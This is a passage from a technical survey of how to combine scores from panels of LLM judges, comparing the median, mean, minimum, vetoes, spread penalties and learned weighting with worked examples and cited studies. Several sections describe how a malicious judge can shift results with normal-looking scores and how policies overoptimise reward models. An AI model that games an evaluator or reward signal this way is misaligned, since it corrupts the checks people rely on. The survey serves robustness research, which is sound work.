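Acharya and colleagues also prove a version of their bound for random honest errors, typically of size σ, but it is too weak for the panels they recommend. It holds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−*n*β²/2), where β is a chosen margin less than ½ − *a*. For three judges, this guaranteed probability never exceeds about 31%. With 10% contamination, five attributes and β = 0.2, the error of a three-judge panel is below about 13.5σ with a guaranteed probability of about 6%. Two sets of scores on five scales from 0 to 4 can be at most 8.9 apart, so when σ = 1 every possible set of scores satisfies the bound.

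Another problem with the random version is that its bound does not shrink as the panel grows. The conference abstract by Acharya and colleagues claims that the error falls in proportion to σ√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of attributes. The longer paper calls an earlier theorem with this rate incorrect. Yet its next remark says that the new upper bound exactly matches a lower bound with this rate, and the workshop version by Acharya and colleagues repeats the claim. The two bounds cannot match, because only the lower bound shrinks as *n* grows.

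The term is missing partly because of a weakness in the proof, since the median of fault-free judges does become more precise as judges are added. But if a fixed share of judges is bad, some error remains however large the panel is. Suppose 20% of a very large panel always gives the top score, and the honest errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The panel's median is then the 62.5th percentile of the honest scores (0.5/0.8), which is 0.32σ too high.

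Acharya and colleagues' lower bound shows why other rules cannot avoid this kind of error. If two answers are close enough in quality, bad judges can make the panel's scores for both follow the same distribution. With 20% contamination, they can do this for differences of up to 0.64σ. No rule can then tell the two answers apart, so at the largest difference every rule must be wrong about one of them by at least 0.32σ. With one attribute and a very large panel, the median's worst error equals this minimum. This is a much better argument for the median than the finite-panel theorem, although it has little bearing on a panel of three judges.

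### The fault-injection experiments

Acharya and colleagues call a panel that uses the geometric median RoPoLL, and they tested it by replacing real scores with faulty ones. They collected scores from 13 open-weight judges with between 4 and 675 billion parameters, on three datasets:

- HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 answers that trained people had graded from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback supplied 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had graded from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
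- HelpSteer 3 supplied pairs of answers in several languages, with a human preference between −4 and 4 for each pair. The workshop version reports 100 pairs. The longer paper says 2,017 in one place, but the roughly 28,000 scores in its released data fit only the smaller number.

The researchers formed four panels of three judges and replaced each judge's output for each answer with a faulty one at a fixed rate, from 0% to 50%. They measured the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight. The table compares the geometric median with the mean in their 89-billion-parameter panel.

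| Injected fault | The faulty scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | RMSEs within about 0.3 of each other |
| Inverted | The true scores on a reversed scale | RMSEs within about 0.3 of each other |
| Random extremes | 0 or the maximum, at random for each attribute | Geometric median better at every rate from 10% |
| Far outliers | The true score plus 10, plus noise with no limit | Geometric median better by a factor of ten to a thousand |

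The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median except on random extremes, where it did worse. That fits the second row of the earlier example, in which a bad judge pulled two attributes in opposite directions.

Acharya and colleagues emphasise a result from a three-judge panel with 38 billion parameters in total, tested on HelpSteer 2 with 30% of scores replaced by random extremes. The panel's RMSE was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, a fair comparison because both rules used the same judges. The largest judge, Mistral-Large-3, had an RMSE of 1.55 on its own. That comparison is less informative because the researchers replaced 30% of its scores too, and a single judge has no other judges' scores to offset the corrupted ones.

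Because the faults affect individual scores, the bad scores are sometimes in the majority. At a 30% fault rate, 44% of answers have one bad score out of three, but about 22% have two or three, and the median is not guaranteed to limit the error on those answers.

This also helps to explain the near tie on zeros. Acharya and colleagues say that zeros and inverted scores leave the mean roughly unchanged on a bounded scale, but a zero lowers the mean of any answer worth more than zero. A simple calculation explains the near tie better. Suppose three honest judges correctly score an answer at *q*, and each score has a probability *p* of turning into a zero. With one zero, the median is still correct and the mean is a third too low. With two zeros, the median is 0 and the mean is *q*/3. At *p* = 0.1, the RMSE is 0.17*q* for the median and 0.20*q* for the mean. The two are equal at *p* = 1/6, and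 by *p* = 0.3 the median is worse, with an RMSE of 0.46*q* against 0.40*q* for the mean.

The median still has the smaller average absolute error at every rate below one half, because it is wrong less often. But its errors are larger when they occur, and RMSE gives large errors more weight. A developer who expects frequent faults in the same direction therefore has to decide whether many moderate errors are worse than a few total failures.

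The largest gaps in the experiments come from far outliers, which a developer can remove by clipping. On HelpSteer 2 at a 40% rate, the RMSE was about 4,951 for the mean and about 9.2 for the geometric median. The mean's error was about 540 times larger, but even the geometric median's estimates were useless on a scale from 0 to 4, where giving every answer a 2 would never be wrong by more than 2 points. At this rate, 35% of answers have at least two bad scores. Clipping would have turned nearly all of these outliers into a 0 or a 4 and kept both errors below 4. The results on random extremes are better evidence for RoPoLL because those scores stay within the scale.

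When no faults were injected and the judges' natural parser failures were removed, the geometric median's RMSE was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. This gap is smaller than in the textbook case of three independent judges with normally distributed errors and a single attribute, where the median's typical error is 16% larger than the mean's. Real judges share some errors that neither the median nor the mean removes, so the choice between them probably matters less.

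In the control experiment mentioned earlier, where the mean was slightly ahead, the researchers replaced judges' scores with the true score plus unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. All three rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, probably because the replacements were closer to the truth than the judges' own scores. The case for RoPoLL requires that real judges' faults be mostly biased, which the control does not show. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on faults that occur naturally.

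### When one of three judges has to step aside

A developer who chooses the median may still end up with the mean on some answers. *DLawBench*, for example, takes the median of its three judges' scores, but it excludes a judge from scoring models made by that judge's vendor and averages the other two scores. This is formally the same rule, since the median of two scores is their mean, but it no longer protects against a bad judge. With two judges, one bad judge can shift the result by up to half the scale, and no majority can overrule it.

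This affects the top of the ranking, which matters most. The judges are GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their vendors made eight of the 26 models tested, including all of the top five. In legal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 came fifth with 0.440, the average of two judges' scores, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview came sixth with 0.435, the median of three. The gap of 0.005 is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 is better, because the two scores come from different rules and different judges. Adding a fourth judge from another vendor would leave three judges for each of these eight models, so a majority could again overrule one bad score.

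### Split panels and small shifts

A split among the honest judges weakens the median, because one bad judge can move it by the gap between the two middle honest scores. On a scale of length *K*, the same judge can move the mean of *n* scores by *K*/*n*, so the median is safer only if the gap is smaller than that. On a ten-point scale, the gap must be less than 3.3 points for three judges, 2 points for five and 1.1 points for nine. The limit is lower in a large panel because one judge moves the mean less, but the middle honest scores are usually closer together too.

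A developer can check for such a split, without knowing which judge is bad, by sorting the five scores. If at most one is bad, the median of the honest four lies between the average of the second and third scores and the average of the third and fourth. For scores of 0, 6, 7, 7 and 8, this range is 6.5 to 7, so the bad judge hardly matters. For 3, 3, 5, 8 and 8, it is 4 to 6.5. If the pass mark is 6, the honest median could fall on either side of it, so a person should look at the answer.

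A malicious judge is harder to deal with when its scores stay within the range of the honest judges' scores. In a panel of five, it can lower the median as far as possible by scoring no higher than the second-lowest honest judge, whose score then becomes the median. An even lower score would not reduce the median any further and would be easier to notice, so the malicious judge can score like an ordinary strict one.

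The resulting shift is small but does not average out over many answers. Suppose the honest judges' errors are independent, normally distributed and typically 1.5 points, and each answer deserves 7 out of 10. The table shows the average effect of one judge that always gives zero.

| Judges | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.33 | −0.85 |
| 5 | −1.40 | −0.45 |
| 9 | −0.78 | −0.23 |

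The median resists a judge that gives zeros much better than the mean does. But in a panel of five, a malicious judge that roughly knows the honest scores can shift the median by the same −0.45 with scores that look normal. A judge that is two points too strict lowers the mean of five by about as much, 0.40. The median has little or no advantage over the mean against a subtly biased judge, and a shift of this size is enough to reorder models with close scores.

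In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that malicious workers in distributed machine learning could defeat the trimmed mean and other robust rules by changing their proposals by less than the honest workers differed among themselves. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi offered a defence in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021). Each worker averages its proposals over many rounds of training, which makes the honest workers agree more closely and leaves malicious workers less room to shift the result unnoticed.

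A panel can only partly copy this defence. Running each judge several times and averaging its scores removes the random part of its error but leaves the disagreement between judges, which was larger than the random error in the *MÖVE* benchmark. A developer can detect a small constant shift in a judge's scores only by comparing them with trusted labels over many answers.

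## The case for taking the lowest score or giving each judge a veto

The median protects equally against scores that are too high and too low. Some developers want more protection against high scores, because passing a bad answer is far worse for them than rejecting a good one. They take the lowest score as the verdict or give every judge a veto.

### Why the lowest score resists overrating

If a panel takes the lowest score and at least one judge scores an answer at or below its true quality, the panel's score cannot exceed that quality, whatever the other judges do. For example, if four of five judges give a dangerous answer a 10, by accident or in collusion, and the fifth gives it a 2, the panel's score is 2. Under the median, three overrating judges would be enough to pass the answer.

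*Vibe Coding on Trial* describes a case where this protection matters a lot. A wrong database query that passes review can silently corrupt an analysis, while rejecting a correct one only sends it to a human reviewer.

An objection can also be better evidence than an approval. A judge that finds one real error in a mathematical proof has shown that the proof is invalid, while a judge that approves the proof may have missed an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies this reasoning. Its most efficient method checks a whole proof, then each half, then smaller parts, and rejects the proof once a check detects an error.

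In the database experiment, six models judged 492 queries, and the researchers ran every query on ten databases to find out which were correct. They tested every possible panel of these judges, requiring a unanimous vote to accept a query. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios accepted slightly fewer wrong queries and still accepted almost all the correct ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. *Vibe Coding on Trial* did not test majority voting, so its results do not show that a veto is better.

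### One strict judge becomes the panel

Taking the lowest score or giving each judge a veto stops one judge from passing a bad answer, but it also lets one faulty or malicious judge reject any answer. Against scores that are too low, the minimum has a breakdown point of 1/*n*, the worst possible.

A parser that turns unreadable replies into zeros does the same damage. The average failure rate in Acharya and colleagues' data is 3.4%. If five judges fail independently at that rate, 16% of all answers get a panel score of zero.

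When a panel takes the lowest score, a judge that is merely too harsh can decide the result. Suppose four honest judges give 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a fifth, which always scores three points too low, gives a 4 instead of a 7. The panel's score is then 4, so the answer fails if the pass mark is 6. It would have passed on the mean (6.4) or the median (7).

If the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the strict judge gives the lowest of the five scores 79% of the time, and an answer worth 7 gets an average panel score of 3.8. If the strict judge scored like the others, the average would be 5.3, which is still too low because the lowest score comes from the judge with the most negative error. With nine honest judges, it would be 4.8. A developer who adds judges therefore has to lower the pass mark to keep the same standard.

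Real judges differ enough in strictness for a veto to matter. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has three models check the same assertions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. The benchmark uses a majority vote, but under a veto the panel could pass at most 41.7%.

### Requiring more than one objection

A developer can keep much of the protection against overrating by taking the second-lowest score. One bad judge can then move the result only between the lowest and second-lowest honest scores, by the order-statistic rule given for the median. The table shows this range for a panel of five with one bad judge.

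| Honest scores | Minimum | Second-lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 0 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 |
| 3, 3, 8, 8 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 to 8 |

In the second row, the two judges who gave a 3 may be right, and the second-lowest score stays at 3 whatever score the fifth judge gives.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the equivalent rule is to reject an answer when at least *v* of the *n* judges object. If the other judges are right, this rule withstands up to *v* − 1 judges that object falsely and up to *n* − *v* judges that never object. A full veto is *v* = 1, and a majority vote among five judges is *v* = 3.

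Honest judges make mistakes too, so the choice of *v* also depends on their error rates. Suppose five independent judges each object to 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones:

| Objections needed | False objectors withstood | Silent judges withstood | Bad answers caught | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 68% | 1% |

If 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, a full veto passes 1 bad answer and rejects 369 good ones. Requiring two objections passes 9 and rejects 73, and a majority vote passes 32 and rejects 8. The full veto does the least harm of the three only if passing a bad answer is more than about 38 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Between about 3 and 38 times, requiring two objections does the least harm.

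If a panel of five judges rejects an answer when at least two object, a faulty judge that objects to everything gives each of the other four a veto. The share of good answers rejected then rises from 8% to 34%.

Changing *v* trades one kind of mistake for the other without making the judges better at telling good answers from bad. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a field where rejecting a good answer is the worse mistake. Valid solutions to open research problems are rare, so rejecting one may lose a discovery. The researchers sampled repeated verdicts from one model, gpt-oss-120b, and allowed at most 5% of valid solutions to be rejected. With that limit, voting filtered out 38% of the invalid solutions to a set of competition problems, and the benefit of further votes levelled off.

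Checking the objections worked better. In Nie and colleagues' system, one component searches a solution for possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. One confirmed error is still enough for rejection. The system filtered out 70% of the invalid solutions under the same 5% limit, and 90% after the researchers trained the checking component. A panel could likewise require an objecting judge to name an error and another judge to confirm it.

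### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Another compromise is to take the mean and subtract a multiple of the spread:

$$\text{score} = \bar{s} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

The sum divided by *n* is the variance of the judges' scores, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The idea is that a high average deserves less trust if one judge's unusually high score produced it.

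Suppose one judge's score is *d* points above the average of the others. Compared with a score equal to that average, it changes the result by

$$\frac{d}{n} - \lambda\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,d^2$$

For five judges and λ = 0.5, a judge that scores *d* points above the others changes the result by 0.2*d* − 0.08*d*². An overrating judge can add at most 0.125 points, by scoring 1.25 points above the others. If it scores more than 2.5 points above them, it lowers the result. A judge that scores too low reduces the result by more than it would reduce the plain mean, because both terms are then negative.

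An outlier in either direction can therefore pull the score down, so a malicious judge can lower an answer's result by giving it a very high score. Suppose four honest judges give a mediocre answer 4, 5, 5 and 6. If the fifth judge gives it a 5, the result is 4.8. If the fifth judge gives it a 10, the result is 3.8.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that this side effect comes from an approximation. It derives the mean, the minimum and the spread penalty from one model, in which an imaginary adversary shifts weight towards the judges with the lowest scores and pays a price β for departing from equal weights. If the price is infinite, the result is the mean, and if it is zero, the result is the minimum. For prices in between, the exact result for a panel is a "soft minimum":

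$$-\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-s_i/\beta}\right)$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread penalty with λ = 1/(2β) approximates this formula. The table compares the rules for honest scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.

| Fifth judge's score | Mean | Minimum | Spread penalty | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (broken) | 5.60 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
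| 4 (three points too strict) | 6.40 | 4 | 5.48 | 5.38 |
| 7 (honest) | 7.00 | 6 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| 10 (too generous) | 7.60 | 6 | 6.68 | 6.97 |

Raising one judge's score never lowers the soft minimum, so a high score cannot count against an answer. But a zero from a broken judge lowers the result almost as much as it does under the spread penalty. Both rules also depend on the scoring scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a λ of 0.5 would penalise the same disagreement ten times as heavily relative to the mean. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, avoids this.

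### The reward-model experiments

Researchers first used minimum scores and penalties for spread with language models in work on reward models, which learn from human preferences to give each answer a single score. Developers use these scores to select answers or to train a model. If they optimise too heavily for the score, it keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, a problem known as overoptimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining several reward models would prevent this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

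The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, so that they had a known standard of quality. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five had the same training data and the same starting model, and differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

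They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Combining five reward models of 44 million parameters each raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when labels were flipped. Taking the plain mean also produced these gains, but with flipped labels it led to overoptimisation, while taking the minimum or applying the variance penalty did not.

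In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which hurt performance. With flipped labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues take this as a sign that training on the mean exploits whichever reward model overrates an answer.

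However, the experiment's design favours taking the lowest score, because it measures the benefit of doing so but not the main drawback. Five models that differ only by seed are unlikely to include one that is broken or much stricter than the rest.

Later tests were less favourable. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and also varied the seeds of the models' initial training. The minimum did worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, though the differences were generally small. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on one summarisation task. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared six rules, using five judges and a choice among 32 answers. Neither the minimum nor a spread penalty clearly differed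 from the plain mean.

Eisenstein and colleagues also noted that when a reward model learns only from comparisons, all its scores for a prompt can shift by any constant without changing its preferences. The minimum would then come from whichever model had the lowest constant, just as it comes from a strict judge. To prevent this, they had to add a term to the training objective that keeps the scores near zero.

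Taking the minimum score or penalising spread does not help when every judge overrates an answer, because there may be no low score or disagreement to reveal the error. Both ideas remain in use despite these limits. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes variance across several reward models as the most common measure of their uncertainty. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues train several language models on separate parts of the preference data and favour answers to which all the models give a high probability. They prove that this avoids overoptimisation when the numbers of prompts and answers are finite.

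### Judges that approve too readily

The case for a veto is strongest if judges mostly err by approving. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore, found such a bias. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

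Researchers used 14 LLM judges to estimate each evaluated model's precision, the share of its feedback that was valid. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 percentage points, a majority vote by up to 14.8, and a "minority veto", which rejects feedback when at least four judges object, by up to 2.8. The project page, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, exaggerates the veto's advantage by comparing the last two figures directly. The 14.8 comes from data in which 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. The majority rule required eight votes for "valid", so a missing vote had the same effect as an objection. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the majority's maximum error fell to 4.8 points. The veto's 2.8 comes from the repaired data, and the researchers used human labels to choose the threshold of four. On held-out data,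 the veto's maximum error was 4.4 points.

The veto helps when replies are missing, because it counts only explicit objections. But it still missed most of the bad feedback, rejecting 30.9% of invalid items compared with 19.2% for the majority. It accepted 95.5% of valid items. Across the 5,520 valid and 453 invalid items that people had labelled, it therefore rejected about 250 valid items and accepted about 310 invalid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel in an estimate of precision, but a student would still see the 310 bad comments. A full veto would not have solved this either. All 14 judges missed at least 26% of the invalid items, and they unanimously recognised only 58% of the valid ones.

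Some panels lean toward rejection. The seven judges of computer code in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) included more strict judges than lenient ones, and the panel rejected 7.5% of correct code when the vote was clear and 33.7% when it was close. Lowering the number of objections needed to reject code would make this worse, so a developer has to measure whether the judges are too strict or too lenient before choosing a threshold.

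Jain and colleagues got their best estimates by correcting for the judges' bias instead of voting. Suppose model *i* has precision *gᵢ*, and judge *j* accepts a share *aⱼ* of valid feedback and rejects a share *rⱼ* of invalid feedback. The judge should then approve this share of the model's feedback:

$$P_{ij} = g_i\,a_j + (1-g_i)(1-r_j)$$

For example, if a judge accepts 97% of valid feedback, rejects 25% of invalid feedback and accepts 95% of a model's feedback, the model's precision is (0.95 − 0.75)/(0.97 − 0.75), or about 91%.

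Different combinations of precisions and judge rates can predict the same approval rates, even though 14 models in both roles give 196 observed rates and only 42 unknowns. Human labels are needed to tell which combination is right. The researchers therefore fitted all the unknowns together and penalised departures from the values known from labelled data. Without labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced it to the level of the best voting rule, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points.

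The figure of 1.2 is not directly comparable with the veto's 2.8. Fitting the correction on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is an average over six single-model tests, while 2.8 is the largest of six errors. Still, with labels for four or more models, the correction had a lower maximum error than the best voting rule, even with the least favourable choice of labelled models. However, the researchers estimate that annotating five models' feedback took 200 hours of work.

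The correction also assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every model's feedback, but the veto results suggest otherwise. If the panel had accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback from every model, its estimate for GPT-4 would have been 5.4 points too high, nearly twice the reported maximum error. The correction estimates only a model's overall precision, so a developer can use it to choose between models but not to decide which comments to withhold from a student.

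## The case for learning how much to trust each judge

Jain and colleagues' correction estimates how each judge errs and removes that error from the result. Other developers build the same idea into the combining rule by estimating how reliable each judge is and weighting its scores or votes to match. A mean or median can only limit the harm from a faulty judge, whereas a learned rule can make the judge useful again if its fault is consistent.

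A developer who knows that a judge reverses its 0-to-10 scale can subtract its scores from 10 and gain another honest judge. Likewise, if a judge picks the better of two answers only 30% of the time, reversing its votes makes it right 70% of the time. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that, with the right weights, the 30% judge contributes as much to a panel as a 70% judge. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time contributes nothing.

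Li also tested whether weak judges are worth keeping, using panels of 38 to 174 judges on four sets of answer pairs with known winners. Li used half of the pairs to fit the weights and a final correction that turned the weighted vote into a probability, then measured the log loss, which is highest for confident mistakes, on the other half. Keeping every judge gave a lower loss than keeping the five most accurate on all four sets, for example 0.006 against 0.013 on RewardBench 2. A wrong verdict has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.006 means that the panel was right on more than 99% of the pairs. That is surprisingly high for deliberately hard comparisons, which is a reason for caution about the size of the effect. Dropping weak judges could still help when the aim was only to pick the winner.

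Reversing the votes of a judge with low accuracy does not always yield useful information. In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024) had small models decide whether answers in the TruthfulQA dataset were truthful. One model was right 43.93% of the time, the same as the share of truthful answers in the dataset, so it had probably called every answer truthful. Reversing its votes would raise its accuracy to 56% without adding any information, because it would then call every answer untruthful. To detect this, a developer needs separate accuracy rates for good and bad answers, as in Jain and colleagues' correction.

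### Weights from the odds of being right

Suppose that judges vote yes or no, that both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, and that judge *i* is right with probability *pᵢ* whichever verdict is correct. A yes from this judge is *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) times as likely if the correct verdict is yes as it is if the correct verdict is no. If the judges err independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up:

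$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here *xᵢ* is 1 for a yes and −1 for a no. When the sum is positive, yes is the more probable verdict. Choosing the more probable verdict for every pattern of votes makes the fewest mistakes, so log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is the best weight for a judge with accuracy *p*. Nitzan and Paroush showed this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

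The weight is 0.41 for a judge that is right 60% of the time, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. It is zero at 50% and negative below that, and a vote with a negative weight counts for the opposite answer.

In practice, a developer has to estimate *p* from a limited number of checks. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that a judge with a perfect record on those checks gets an infinite weight, so ten correct verdicts out of ten would let it overrule any number of other judges. Li avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, which gives the same judge a weight of log(11/1), or 2.40. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse the weight *p* − ½, which cannot exceed ½ but makes less use of a single excellent judge.

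The checks may contain errors. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models this by having imperfect assessors rate the voters. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% appears to be right 82% of the time, and its weight falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Inexact weights can still be useful. In the model of *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), even weights with random errors can lead almost any mix of incompetent voters to the right decision.

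### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Trusted labels are expensive, so many learned rules don't use them. Most of these rules build on an algorithm that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It starts with provisional verdicts, rates each judge by its agreement with them, uses the ratings to revise the verdicts, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose five judges vote on ten answers. A and B are each wrong once, while C, D and E are each wrong four times. The majority is wrong only on answer 10, where C, D and E are all wrong.

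| Judge | Answers it gets wrong | Agreement with the majority | Weight | Agreement with the revised verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 2 | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 9 of 10 |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |
| D | 5, 6, 7, 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |
| E | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |

Judges A and B agree with the majority slightly more often than the others do. On answer 10, their combined weight of 2.77 exceeds the 2.54 of C, D and E, so the verdict changes. All ten verdicts are now correct, and the ratings in the last column match the judges' true accuracies. This is a simplified version of the algorithm. The full version keeps a probability for each verdict and estimates a table of each judge's errors, so it can detect a judge that says yes to everything.

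The method relies on good judges agreeing with each other more than bad ones do. Now suppose that A, B and C are each wrong three times, on different answers, while D and E come from the same model family and make the same four mistakes:

| Judge | Answers it gets wrong | Agreement with the majority | Weight | Agreement with the revised verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 6 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 5 of 10 |
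| B | 2, 7, 8 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 5 of 10 |
| C | 3, 9, 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 5 of 10 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |

The majority is wrong on answers 1, 2 and 3, where one of the better judges sides with D and E. Because D and E vote together, they are in the majority on nine of the ten answers, and the algorithm gives them most of the weight. They then overrule the other three judges on answer 4 too, so the number of correct verdicts falls from seven to six. The algorithm rates the two worst judges as perfect and the three best as no better than chance.

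Something similar seems to happen with real judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested the Dawid-Skene algorithm on four datasets. On MNLI, which is about whether one sentence follows from another, the algorithm was right on 70.7% of the items and a plain majority vote on 72.0%. The algorithm beat the majority on only one dataset, by 0.8 points. Weights based on labels did little better than the majority, with 72.2% on MNLI and no gain on the other three. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes the errors judges share to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused instructions, and models the correlations between judges directly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the best voting method depends on the pattern of shared error, so they recommend choosing the method on trusted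 examples before applying it to new data.

Small datasets also make it hard to estimate a full error table for each judge. On a five-point scale, each table has 25 cells, and most stay nearly empty if there are only 50 answers. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the table with five numbers per judge: one for how closely its scores follow quality, and four for where it draws the lines between adjacent scores. On 1,600 news summaries, the correlation with human scores was 0.521 for the mean, 0.555 for Dawid-Skene and 0.556 for AGORA. With samples of 50 summaries, Dawid-Skene dropped to 0.529, about the same as the mean, while AGORA stayed at 0.550. But the trimmed mean, which doesn't use any estimates of how each judge behaves, reached 0.545.

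Ahn had deliberately put judges of unequal quality in that panel. In thirty random panels of five, again with 50 answers, AGORA's lead over the mean was at most 0.008 on each of three datasets, and Dawid-Skene did worse than the mean on all three. AGORA helped more when judges varied widely in how much they agreed with the rest of the panel, which a developer can measure without labels. Its accuracy also held up after Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random scores. Such judges are easy to identify because they agree with nobody, whereas judges with shared errors can look like the best on the panel. AGORA also requires every judge's influence to be positive, so it can ignore a judge that is reliably wrong but cannot reverse that judge's scores.

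### Letting the weights depend on the question

A judge may be good at mathematics and poor at history, which a single weight cannot express. SkillAggregation therefore adds a small language model, GPT-2, that reads each item and predicts the correct verdict. Two numbers for each judge describe how often it votes yes when the correct verdict is yes, and how often it votes no when the correct verdict is no. In one version, these numbers also vary with the item. The program adjusts GPT-2 and the numbers until together they predict the judges' votes. It then combines GPT-2's prediction with the votes, using the same reasoning as the log-odds rule.

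An over-confident judge that always reports a probability near 0 or 1 would receive too high a skill estimate, because only a high estimate can reproduce such extreme votes. Sun and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the skill estimates down, and it improved the results with small judges on all three datasets they tried.

| Dataset (judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters) | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | SkillAggregation, weights varying with the item |
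|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, invented facts in dialogue | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, human preferences | 63.9% | 64.7% | 64.4% |

Better weights explain only part of the large gain on HaluEval. When the researchers trained GPT-2 only to imitate the majority vote, it reached 78.8%, which accounts for about half of the improvement, so the panel benefited from what amounts to an extra judge. With only 1,000 items to learn from, SkillAggregation did not reliably beat a majority vote. Sun and colleagues had also removed the judges that performed near or below chance, so the results don't show whether the method can use a reversed judge.

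On Chatbot Arena, some weak judges consistently preferred whichever answer came first. Asking every judge twice, with the answers in both orders, raised the majority vote's accuracy to 66.3%, a bigger gain than any learned rule achieved on the original votes. SkillAggregation's lead over the majority vote stayed small, at 0.6 points. Correcting a known fault directly can therefore help more than learning how much weight to give each judge, although here it doubled the number of model calls.

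### Fitting a rule to human ratings

With trusted ratings, a developer can fit the combining rule directly. The simplest version is linear regression, which chooses a constant *c* and a weight *wⱼ* for each judge so that the formula below comes as close as possible to the ratings:

$$\hat{q} = c + \sum_{j} w_j s_j$$

The constant corrects for a judge's leniency, a larger weight stretches compressed scores, and a negative weight corrects a reversed scale. An additive model replaces each term *wⱼsⱼ* with a smooth curve, so it can also correct a judge that is accurate in the middle of the scale but too generous at the top. A small neural network can also let one judge's score change how much another's counts, for example by giving helpfulness no weight when an answer is false.

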